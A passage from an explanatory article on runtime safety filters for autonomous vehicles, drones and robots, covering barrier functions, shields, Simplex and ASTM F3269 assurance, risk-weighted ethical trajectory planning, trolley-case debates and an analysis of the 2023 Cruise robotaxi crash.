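Suppose the car is 60 m away at 20 m/s, with b = 4 m/s² and α = 1 per second. Then h is 10 m, and the limit is 4 × (10/20 − 1) = −2 m/s². If the network proposes to speed up, the filter substitutes the nearest action that meets the limit, which is braking at 2 m/s². If the network was already going to brake at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At the same speed, the limit tightens as the car gets closer:

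| Distance | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 30 m | 2 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 10 m | −2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 | −4 m/s² |

At 60 m, the car could hold its speed with α = 2 but would have to brake at 3 m/s² with α = 0.5. For any α, the filter never requires more than the 4 m/s² the brakes can supply. The condition also prevents h from shrinking faster than exponentially. With α = 1, an h of 10 m can fall no lower than 3.7 m after one second and 1.4 m after two, and it never falls below zero.

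All this depends on choosing the right h. The obvious choice is the distance itself, h = d. Braking affects d only indirectly, by changing how fast it falls, so engineers use a high-order barrier, which also constrains the second derivative. For the car, one version requires a ≤ α₀d − α₁v. With α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 2, this lets the car hold 20 m/s until it is 40 m from the wall, which is ten metres too late to stop in time. The barrier guarantees safety only for a car with unlimited brakes. Singletary and colleagues note that systematic methods exist for finding valid barriers when the controls have no limits, but that the problem becomes hard when they do.

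Barrier functions therefore need a model of the motion and an h that accounts for the machine's limits. Once engineers have these, the filter takes very little time to run. The drone filter in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took 91 microseconds per correction on average and never more than 385. Barrier functions also extend to groups of vehicles, for example with one barrier for each pair.

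Barrier and reachability methods can be combined. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that barriers can be short-sighted, whereas reachability accounts for a whole manoeuvre. A hybrid computes a reachability value, then lets it decline gradually, as a barrier would, when the system is far from danger.

### Shields built from rules

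Some safety rules concern the order of events more than distances and speeds. A warehouse might require a cart to wait until a crossing is clear of other carts before entering. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually", expresses such rules exactly. An algorithm can use a rule to build a shield, which overrides any action that would break the rule.

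The algorithm treats the problem as a game. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the variables into those the system controls and those the environment controls, such as the other carts. The algorithm then finds the states from which the cart can obey the rule whatever the other carts do. It uses the same backward search as before, here in a finite model, and produces a list of permitted actions for each state.

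Shields can also keep the trials safe during reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error. In the experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and usually learned better. According to the paper, the main drawback is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The computation also grows with the number of states. On a floor of 100 squares, two carts have 10,000 joint positions, and five have ten billion.

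An ordinary shield also relies on current information. If messages arrive late, the cart in the crossing may have moved. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built shields that tolerate such delays by accounting for every state the system could have reached since the last observation.

### The Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269

The Simplex architecture is a simple way to use a safe set. It switches between an untrusted controller that does the job well and a trusted one that is simple enough to verify. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a version in which the switch predicts the system's state one time step after the untrusted controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through unaltered. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

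The switch doesn't need a map of the whole safe set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a switch that predicts the state each command would lead to, then simulates the trusted controller from there for a fixed number of steps. The command passes only if every simulated state is within limits and the last one is in a small set of states that the trusted controller is known never to leave, such as standing still.

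For the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, a Simplex switch that checks every tenth of a second would do nothing until the wall was about 52 m away, then brake at full force. The barrier filter with α = 1 starts restricting the car at 70 m and brakes gently at first. The switch interferes less often than the barrier filter but more abruptly.

Aviation has a standard for this kind of arrangement, written with drones in mind. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269, offers it as an alternative to the traditional approach, in which developers must show before flight that each piece of software and hardware meets the required level of rigour. That is very hard to do for a neural network. F3269 calls the untrusted part the *complex function* and surrounds it with four components that do have to meet the traditional standard:

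- The input manager checks incoming data, for instance by comparing independent measurements with known models of how they should vary together.
- The safety monitor watches for behaviour that approaches fixed bounds.
- The switch selects whose commands reach the aircraft.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state, either by ending the flight safely or by carrying on with reduced abilities.

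A person may serve as the complex function or the recovery function. The assurance covers only problems that the monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. Within those limits, developers can use car parts or commercial software with no aviation history, and can update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But ASTM acknowledged that when it wrote the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones that contain complex functions.

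### Plans that carry their own emergency manoeuvre

In traffic, the safe set changes as other road users move. Pek and Althoff therefore let a car follow a plan only if it includes a verified emergency manoeuvre. An ordinary planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a comfortable route based on what other road users will most likely do. A second program computes every position those road users could legally reach. It then finds the last point on the route from which the car could still avoid all those positions, and attaches an emergency manoeuvre that starts there.

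The emergency manoeuvre must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely. This is often a standstill, but a car on a motorway can instead end the manoeuvre under the control of a cruise-control system that has been proved correct. That example comes from *SanDRA* (2025), which puts a similar check around a large language model that makes driving decisions.

The safety proof works by induction, like the one for RSS. It starts with a parked car, which is safe. While a moving car follows one verified plan, it tries to verify the next. If it succeeds, it switches to the new plan; otherwise, it still has the old plan's emergency manoeuvre, which remains valid.

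Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules. Their own guarantee assumes that others drive legally, although the prediction can be adjusted for anyone who has already broken the law. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this property "legal safety". The guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light without warning, but its advantage is that traffic law, unlike common sense, is written down.

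They ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, simulating the other moving vehicles in the car's software for safety. In one experiment, they gave the car a deliberately unsafe planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and put a foam dummy vehicle in its lane. The car stopped just short of the dummy. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three scenarios they describe in detail.

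They also checked how often the method would intervene in real traffic, using recordings of a person driving a 17 km route near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. Their percentages imply that 47 of these were justified: in 26 the driver was following too closely, in 18 the car's estimate of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had stepped into the road. The other 54 were false alarms. Most arose because the software lacked information about who had right of way, 14 came from errors in the solver, and seven from a car that turned into a parking area missing from the map. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. That is a minor disruption, but the method never controlled the car on these drives, so the recordings cannot show how other drivers would react to the braking.

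The emergency manoeuvre can also be too gentle. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a comfortable stop takes longer, so the program has to predict further ahead. The regions that other road users might occupy then grow, so more plans fail the check.

### Filters on a fighter jet and a learned drone

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a filter on a modified F-16. A human pilot stood in for the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. Since a jet cannot stop in midair, the backup was a level 180-degree turn. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, this turn has a radius of about 2.4 km, so a jet flying straight at a forbidden area must start turning at least that far away.

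The filter continually simulated the turn from the jet's current state and found the smallest margin it would leave. It then mixed the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrank. The jet completed all 14 test points, some of which combined an altitude floor with an invisible boundary. In some tests it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real control system responds in a more complicated way than the simplified model. The team's "100% success rate" includes those tests. The filter also cut in earlier than necessary near the floor, and the jet bobbed up and down while the pilot kept pushing against the limit. Singletary heads a company that develops such filters.

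Zhang and colleagues added a filter to a learned policy that flew a quadrotor through obstacles using a depth camera. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning on 1,000 simulated quadrotors at once. The policy chose the thrust and tilt a hundred times a second, and the filter, a high-order barrier, adjusted them to keep the drone away from the nearest obstacle point. They compared the policy with and without the filter in 400 simulated trials at each speed, counting a trial as a success if the drone reached its goal without a collision.

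| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

The filter acted in 13% of control steps. It nearly halved the failures at 7 m/s, but one trial in four still failed, even though the paper describes the filter as projecting each command onto a "provably safe set". One likely reason for the remaining failures is that the published optimisation includes the collision condition but no limit on what the motors can deliver. The same omission lets the braking car hold its speed until 40 m.

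The real drone did better, but on easier courses. Zhang and colleagues made ten flights at each of three speeds in four indoor layouts, 120 in all, and reported one failure at 5 m/s and three at 7 m/s. They don't say how often the filter intervened in these flights, and they did not repeat them without it, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the filter. In simulation with moving obstacles, the drone failed 36 of 100 trials, mainly because some obstacles came from outside the camera's view. The real drone completed all ten flights past a moving obstacle, but the obstacle moved at only 0.5 m/s.

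### Wrong models and wrong measurements

A filter's guarantee, like the RSS proof, fails if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. Suppose a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s². When the car is 60 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, the filter calculates a margin of 10 m, but the car needs 67 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it will hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

Measurement errors have a similar effect. If a sensor always reports the obstacle 5 m farther away than it is, the filter will let the car reach it at up to the same 23 km/h. If the sensor misses the obstacle, the filter has no barrier to enforce. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view, so their proof depends on perception as much as the RSS proof does.

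Small violations are common on real hardware. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) reports three flights of an exploring drone with no contacts. In one flight, the barrier value fell below zero, and the drone, which has a radius of 22 cm, came within 25 cm of an obstacle. It avoided a collision because the engineers had set the barrier at 35 cm. The operator also helped prevent contact by stepping in when the drone got too close to something, which ended some flights early. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor flying down a cluttered hallway also crossed its barrier slightly without hitting anything.

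Delay adds to the error. In the drone flights in *FastBridge* (2026), the typical command was 81.5 milliseconds old. A drone flying at 7 m/s covers 57 cm in that time, more than the exploring drone's 35 cm margin.

A robust filter builds the worst case into the safe set. If the brakes might supply only 3 m/s² and the distance might be wrong by 5 m, the filter can assume both and start full braking at 72 m instead of 50 m. Reachability analysis does the same when it assumes the worst possible disturbances. This restores the guarantee as long as the real errors stay within the assumed limits, but it shrinks the safe set. It helps little with errors that have no natural limit, such as a missed pedestrian. For those, developers need other defences, such as independent sensors and monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs.

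Probabilistic versions allow some failures but limit how likely they are. Cano Córdoba tested shields of this kind in simulated valet parking with pedestrians. Such shields are useful when guarding against the worst case would rule out every action, but the limit must be chosen carefully because small risks add up. A filter that allows a one-in-a-million chance of harm at each decision, ten times a second, could allow a 3.5% chance of harm in an hour. To meet the target of one hazardous event in ten million hours, the limit would have to be about three in a trillion per decision.

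### Safe sets that a network has learned

When calculating the safe set exactly takes too much computation, developers often train a second network to estimate it. The filter then has the same weakness it was meant to correct in the controller, because it also relies on a network that may be wrong in unfamiliar states.

Guan and Li's method guarantees in theory that a car will recover from any disturbance that leaves it within the feasible or recoverable set, but in practice networks estimate both sets. Adding the method to an existing driving model reduced safety incidents by 48% across 1,708 simulated city scenarios, which is a useful improvement but far short of the guarantee. The remaining incidents could be due to errors in the estimates or to situations from which no correction would have saved the car.

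*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a learned barrier that worked in real time, but acknowledges that only experiments, and no proof, show that it meets the barrier condition. On a ground robot, the barrier's value briefly went negative, and a physical margin prevented a collision.

One response is to train the network to err on the side of calling a state unsafe. *ConDR* (2026) did this for simulated systems with up to 13 variables, and had the lowest collision rate of the methods it compared, sometimes zero, without intervening more often. That weakens the objection that caution always reduces performance. Zero collisions in a few hundred simulated starts per run is evidence that the estimate is good, but a proof would have to cover the states between the samples.

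### Too much caution

Filters can also interfere with a controller's task. Zhang and colleagues found that their drone did worse at 3 m/s than at 5 m/s. They think the filter's corrections at low speed were large compared with the policy's own commands, so the drone sometimes got stuck. A stationary drone may still satisfy its barrier. In the hallway flight, the drone ended up hovering at a dead end, which is safe but would not complete a task such as a delivery.

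A filter may also make a learned policy less reliable by pushing it into situations unlike those in its training data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested this with a robot arm working near a person. The robot completed its task 43% of the time with a barrier filter, which pushed the arm away from its planned path, and 80% of the time with a filter that slowed the arm but kept it on that path. The barrier filter had often left the arm in positions from which the policy could not recover.

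Slowing down does not help if something blocks the path. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead trains the robot on demonstrations that complete the same task along different routes, so that it can continue after the filter has moved it. Another approach is to vary how strict the filter is. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tested this on small race cars, making the filter stricter when the policy was less confident. The cars matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions. These tests were preliminary, and the method depends on the policy being less confident when it is wrong.

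Filters work best when the hazard is fixed and well mapped. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy hit the road boundaries an average of 7 to 29 times, depending on the scenario, but never hit them when a barrier filter was added.

### When there is no safe stop

Every method so far needs a safe state for the system to end in. For a car this is usually a standstill, though even that can fail. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. An aircraft has fewer options. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so hovering does not belong in a set of states that must stay safe indefinitely.

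Suppose a drone is flying at 10 m/s, 60 m above a crowd, when its motors fail. Ignoring air resistance, it will hit the ground about 3.5 seconds later and about 35 m further on. Anyone along that stretch of its path is at risk, and no command can change this. If motor failure counts among the disturbances, the drone left the safe set before the motors failed, when it came within 35 m of the crowd horizontally.

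The best reply is to apply the filter earlier, when the route is chosen. A planner could require that the drone always have an empty landing place within reach, just as Pek and Althoff require an emergency manoeuvre for every plan. An operator could also fit a parachute or a spare motor as a fallback, which would enlarge the safe set. Either measure may make some deliveries impossible, and neither covers the case where a crowd gathers under a drone whose battery is failing in flight. Every option then carries some chance of injuring someone, so a filter that sorts actions only into safe and unsafe would reject them all.

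## Weighing an action against the risk it puts on people

The failing drone above a crowd is an extreme case of a problem that everyday driving poses at much lower stakes. Overtaking a cyclist, for example, always carries some chance of hitting the cyclist. Many planners therefore score each manoeuvre open to them and carry out the one with the lowest cost:

cost = risk to people + lost progress + discomfort

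In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) calculate the risk to each person separately, multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. The planner's scoring formula also includes delay and harsh braking or steering, and gives each term a weight. The weights determine how much risk the car will accept to save time. If one second of delay has the same weight as a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, the car will accept up to a ten-in-a-million chance of serious injury to save ten seconds.

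The planner also has to combine risks over the whole manoeuvre. Suppose the chance of touching the cyclist is 3 in a million at each of ten successive moments. Adding these to get 30 in a million would overstate the danger, because most of them would be the same collision. Geisslinger and colleagues take the largest value, 3 in a million, which is too low if the moments are separate dangers. They treat collisions with different road users as independent, which at such small probabilities is almost the same as adding their probabilities.

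### Where the numbers come from

The collision probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. It gives a most likely path with a bell curve of uncertainty around it, and the planner calculates how much of that curve overlaps the car's path. Geisslinger and colleagues count only this uncertainty and leave out errors in perception and control, so a pedestrian the car fails to detect adds nothing to the score.

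A small error in the width of the probability curve can greatly change the estimated risk. If a car passes a cyclist with 1.5 m to spare and the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 m for the cyclist's sideways position, the chance of contact is about 0.3 in a million. If the true standard deviation is 0.4 m, the chance is about 88 in a million, roughly 300 times higher. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) found such overconfidence in a prediction network from Geisslinger's group, especially about the first moments of the predicted motion. The network also often gave physically impossible predictions. They replaced the worst predictions with ones that assumed constant speed and turning rate.

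The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a crash would change each person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions:

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a cyclist crossing its path at 18 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 38 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula converts this change in speed, together with the part of the vehicle that takes the impact, into a harm value between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted this formula to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so that harm corresponds to the probability of a serious injury. They deliberately ignored age, gender and damage to property.

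### Two ways past a cyclist

Once the car has a risk for each person, it needs a rule for combining them, and the rule can decide the manoeuvre. In an invented example, a driverless car with one passenger is about to pass a cyclist on a road with a concrete barrier. Manoeuvre A goes close to the cyclist, with a 10-in-a-million chance of a collision that would do a harm of 0.4 to the cyclist and 0.02 to the passenger. Manoeuvre B keeps closer to the barrier. The chance of hitting the cyclist falls to 6 in a million, but there is now a 4-in-a-million chance of hitting the barrier, with a harm of 0.62 to the passenger. In units of one in a million (10⁻⁶), the risks are:

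| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Passenger | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Highest individual risk | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Difference between the two | 3.8 | 0.2 |

A planner that minimises the total picks A. One that protects the worst-off person, or makes the risks as equal as possible, picks B.

The argument for A is that it injures fewer people. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the cyclist or the passenger would have good reason to prefer it. The argument for B is that under A the cyclist bears 95% of the risk of a trip that benefits only the passenger.

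Both rules that favour B have awkward consequences in other cases. Judged on equality alone, a manoeuvre that put a risk of 5.0 on each person would rank above B, although both would face less risk under B. Protecting the worst-off would mean raising the passenger's risk from 0.2 to 3.9 to lower the cyclist's from 4.0 to 3.9.

### The ethical trajectory planner

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that mixes these rules. It generates many possible paths and sorts them into four levels of validity, partly by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk. It then picks the cheapest path from the best level available, drives it for one time step and starts again. If no path is fully valid, it ignores comfort and progress and looks only at risk. The risk cost is:

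J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk per person, J_E the average difference in risk between pairs of people, J_M the greatest possible harm to anyone, and J_R a discount for people who are themselves responsible for the danger. The w's are weights. In the cyclist example, J_B is 2.1 for A and 2.5 for B, and J_E is 3.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With only these two terms, the planner picks A if the weight on J_E is less than a ninth of the weight on J_B, and otherwise B.

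The third term follows the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the worst-off, but it leaves out the probability of harm. The worst harm is 0.4 under A and 0.62 under B, so this term favours A, whereas comparing the highest individual risks favours B. It could also far outweigh the other terms, because a harm of 0.4 is 100,000 times the cyclist's risk of 4 in a million. Geisslinger and colleagues shrink the harm by raising it to a power, so the choice of that power matters as much as the term's weight.

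The responsibility term applies to people who break traffic rules, for example by running in front of a car because they know it will stop. Motor vehicles also get a small share of responsibility because of their mass. The planner is meant never to gain by endangering a responsible person. That requires dividing J_R by the number of people, as in J_B, but the published formula omits this division. With five road users, someone with a responsibility of 0.3 would have a weight of 0.2 − 0.3, which is negative.

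Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some from recordings and some designed to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner, with equal weights, against a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner put about as much risk on the car's occupants as the selfish one did, and much less on other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore the most risk because a crash hurts them more. When the researchers added up the harm from the crashes that occurred in simulation, the ethical planner's advantage over the selfish one for people outside the car was much less clear, which they attribute partly to the small number of crashes.

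The other road users in these scenes never reacted to the car, so the study did not test the responsibility term. Geisslinger and colleagues also leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to public agreement, so the planner carries out an ethical decision that someone else still has to make.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the paper in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise it, their criticism is that the planner took some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. The cyclist example shows such a conflict. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but it does not justify putting one principle ahead of another.

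Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner assesses every risk from the car's side. A driver with a robotaxi in the blind spot cannot predict its next move, so cutting in may be dangerous for the driver even when the robotaxi's planner rates it as safe. Their own planner estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car and adds the risk from those users' point of view. In 683 simulated scenes, compared with a version that considered only the car's risk, it increased that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced each other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. A version that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it endangered the car without consistently reducing their risk much further. But the researchers assigned the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and measured success by the same risk estimates that the planner minimises.

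### Updating the risk on the move

These planners assume that the car's own equipment works normally. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates risk at runtime without that assumption. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which runs from threats to loss of control to consequences, with barriers that may stop one leading to the next. It gives each barrier a probability of success that depends on the weather, known faults and the output of runtime monitors. The rate of collisions is then the rate of threats multiplied by the chance that every barrier fails.

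Suppose a car comes up behind a slow vehicle once every two minutes. Its main controller slows the car in time in 98% of cases, and emergency braking prevents a crash in 90% of the rest. The estimated rate is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.001 collisions a minute. If a monitor detects a blurred camera and the controller's success rate drops to 80%, the estimate rises tenfold. The multiplication assumes that, in a given set of conditions, emergency braking is no more likely to fail when the controller has failed.

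Hartsell and colleagues estimated these probabilities from simulated drives and checked them on 608 more. The estimates tracked the actual collisions better than a fixed rate did, even though the fixed rate had the advantage of being calculated from those same drives. Above one collision a minute, the estimates were too high. The simulated car crashed 0.829 times a minute on average, about 500 million times the target of one hazardous event in ten million hours, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy at the rates a real robotaxi needs. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 m in the added time.

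### Hazards the machine has to know about

A bow-tie diagram contains only hazards that engineers listed beforehand. A household robot told to put a plastic bowl beside the sink may judge the flat top of a hot stove suitable, and engineers may not have listed that hazard. Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, in *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, propose giving the robot general "safety principles", such as that plastic close to intense heat is dangerous. The robot's learned model of the world records that the bowl is plastic and the stove is hot. When the robot simulates putting the bowl on the stove, the principle matches and adds a risk to that simulated outcome.

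The planner then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total, where each step adds 1 plus its risk in per cent. It can also keep the robot further from danger by calculating the risk if the robot acted at random. If one of three possible actions is fatal, the situation has a risk of 33%. If one of three actions leads into that situation, the risk two steps before the fatal outcome is 11%.

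Ertle and colleagues tried this in an arcade game with pools of acid. The agent took a nine-step route, staying away from the acid where it could, but a narrow passage left a risk of 11% with a margin of two actions. Adding a moving monster and a jewel to collect increased the number of situations from 23 to 816, which suggests that the number in a real kitchen would quickly become unmanageable.

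The method assumes that the robot's components are free of faults and that its model of the surroundings is complete. Ertle and colleagues admit that neither condition is trivial to meet. If the robot fails to recognise the bowl as plastic, or has no principle that covers a new hazard, it adds no penalty to the dangerous plan. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, describes an alternative, which is to start with a small set of states known to be safe and expand it, but notes that this can be too restrictive. For example, a household robot that treated every unfamiliar combination of objects as dangerous would complete few of its tasks.

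### Trolley cases and everyday risk

Public debate has focused on a rarer problem, in which a car must hit one of two groups of people. It derives from the trolley cases of the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) mentions a survey in which about 90% of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, but only about 10% thought it permissible to push a man off a footbridge into its path to stop it. Both actions kill one person to save five, so most people evidently care about more than the number of deaths.

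The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million answers to such choices from people in 233 countries and territories. It forced them to choose a side. When a smaller study added the option of treating both sides equally, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Researchers dispute whether the preference for saving more lives also depends on the format. A 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair reports that 81.6% still wanted to save the larger group when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found the figures apparently reversed, with 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives. If Hölzer is right, the book loses one of its main pieces of evidence.

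A German government commission had already rejected some of these comparisons. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the commission's 20 rules from 2017 forbid crash algorithms from considering personal attributes and put human life before property. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model complies with both requirements.

Hölzer also raises the practical objection that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are present. Sensors may still cause unintended unequal treatment, since children are smaller and harder to detect. Chen and colleagues cite two further criticisms. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that real crashes involve uncertain outcomes that develop over time, unlike a single choice between two known results. Patrick Lin argues that ordinary settings, such as following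 distance and the space a car leaves when passing a cyclist, distribute far more risk than rare dilemmas do. IEAI, the Munich institute that funded the ethical planner, likewise calls for research on all road situations.

Paulo and Kirchmair reply that a simplified case isolates the moral question, as a laboratory experiment isolates a cause. They have a point, because the same question arises when a fleet makes a small choice many times. If each of the roughly 51,000 driverless rides a day in California included one pass like the example, the fleet would make a million of them in about 20 days. Over those million passes, manoeuvre A would seriously injure about four cyclists, and manoeuvre B about five people, half of them passengers. Nobody would know in advance who would be injured, but the choice between total harm and its distribution is the same as in a trolley case. Lin's argument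 is still the better guide to where developers should focus their effort, because they make these everyday choices whether they mean to or not.

### Worse off than if the car had done nothing

Every score so far measures expected harm, the average over everything that might happen after an action. Counterfactual harm instead measures how much worse off someone ends up than if the system had not acted. Suppose a pedestrian has a 10% chance of injury whether the car brakes or swerves. If both actions would injure the pedestrian in the same circumstances, swerving leaves the pedestrian no worse off than braking. But if swerving causes injury only where braking would have avoided it, one time in ten the car hurts someone who would have been fine. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but most people would blame the car much more in the second.

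"Not acting" is easiest to define when a car is already standing still, and harder when it is moving. Switching from manoeuvre A to B adds 2.4 to the passenger's risk, while switching from B to A adds 1.6 to the cyclist's, so who is made worse off depends on which manoeuvre is the default. Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default in a crash rather than swerve, which would supply a baseline. Even then, a car programmed never to make anyone worse off could not accept a tiny risk to one person to save five. Investigators also cannot observe the crash that didn't happen, so they need to model it, as Xiao and colleagues did when they replayed crashes with a substitute driver.

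### How much risk is acceptable

The manoeuvre a system ranks best may still be too dangerous. Engineers have three common tests for whether a risk is acceptable, and these can give different results. *Maximum acceptable risk* limits the risk to any person or from any type of event. *Positive risk balance* requires the system to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. *As low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, requires developers to keep reducing risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

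Suppose the limit is 3.0 in a million for each person, and human drivers passing cyclists on the same road create a total risk of 6.0. Manoeuvre A fails the first test because it puts a risk of 4.0 on the cyclist, while B passes. Both pass the second test. But if the car could wait ten seconds behind the cyclist until the road widens, at a total risk of 0.3, neither A's risk nor B's would be as low as reasonably practicable, unless the ten seconds were worth more than the injuries avoided. Real roads often allow this third option, which trolley cases exclude by design.

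The limit is the easiest test to check, but someone has to choose it. Geisslinger and colleagues quote a United Nations document that forbids "any non-tolerable risk" without giving a figure, and their planner may exceed its limit if every alternative does too. Limiting the risk of each manoeuvre also doesn't limit how many the car makes. ReSonAte instead sets a maximum rate for each severity class, and can trigger a fallback such as stopping when the estimated rate exceeds that maximum.

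Hölzer warns that a system may achieve a positive balance by reducing crashes overall, yet move danger from people in cars to people outside them. Estimating the balance also requires a fair comparison with human crash rates, which is difficult. ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) avoids that comparison, but it requires developers to know what else the machine could have done and to decide how much weight to give delay.

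### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk did the opposite. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

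| Seconds from impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
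| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 |

The robotaxi had accelerated while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because it predicted, correctly, that she would be clear in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for anyone on a crossing. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the software predicted that her path and the Nissan's would meet, but it did not consider collisions between other road users. Tolksdorf and colleagues also leave such collisions out of their planner because they assume the car's movements do not affect them. In this case the collision with the Nissan did matter, because it threw her in front of the robotaxi.

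The robotaxi's software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, and by the end it was braking for an unidentified obstacle. Cruise wrote in its summary that the robotaxi "unavoidably" struck her. But Koopman reports that Exponent's analysis found the robotaxi would have avoided any contact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

When the robotaxi first stopped, it had misclassified the collision as a side impact, partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view near the bumper. It was not tracking anyone in front of it or underneath. Because of a map error, it also did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over would have been reasonable for a car hit from the side in a live traffic lane. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The robotaxi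 finally stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The published findings describe a reaction triggered by the type of collision, with no weighing of risks. A risk score could have produced the same result if it had set the chance of a trapped person to zero. Suppose staying put would have created a risk of 5 in a million for other road users, and pulling over a risk of 1 in a million. If driving off with someone under the car does a harm of 0.9, pulling over is worthwhile only if the chance of a trapped person is below about 4.4 in a million. An estimate that low is not justified when the car has just hit an obstacle it had intermittently classified as a pedestrian.

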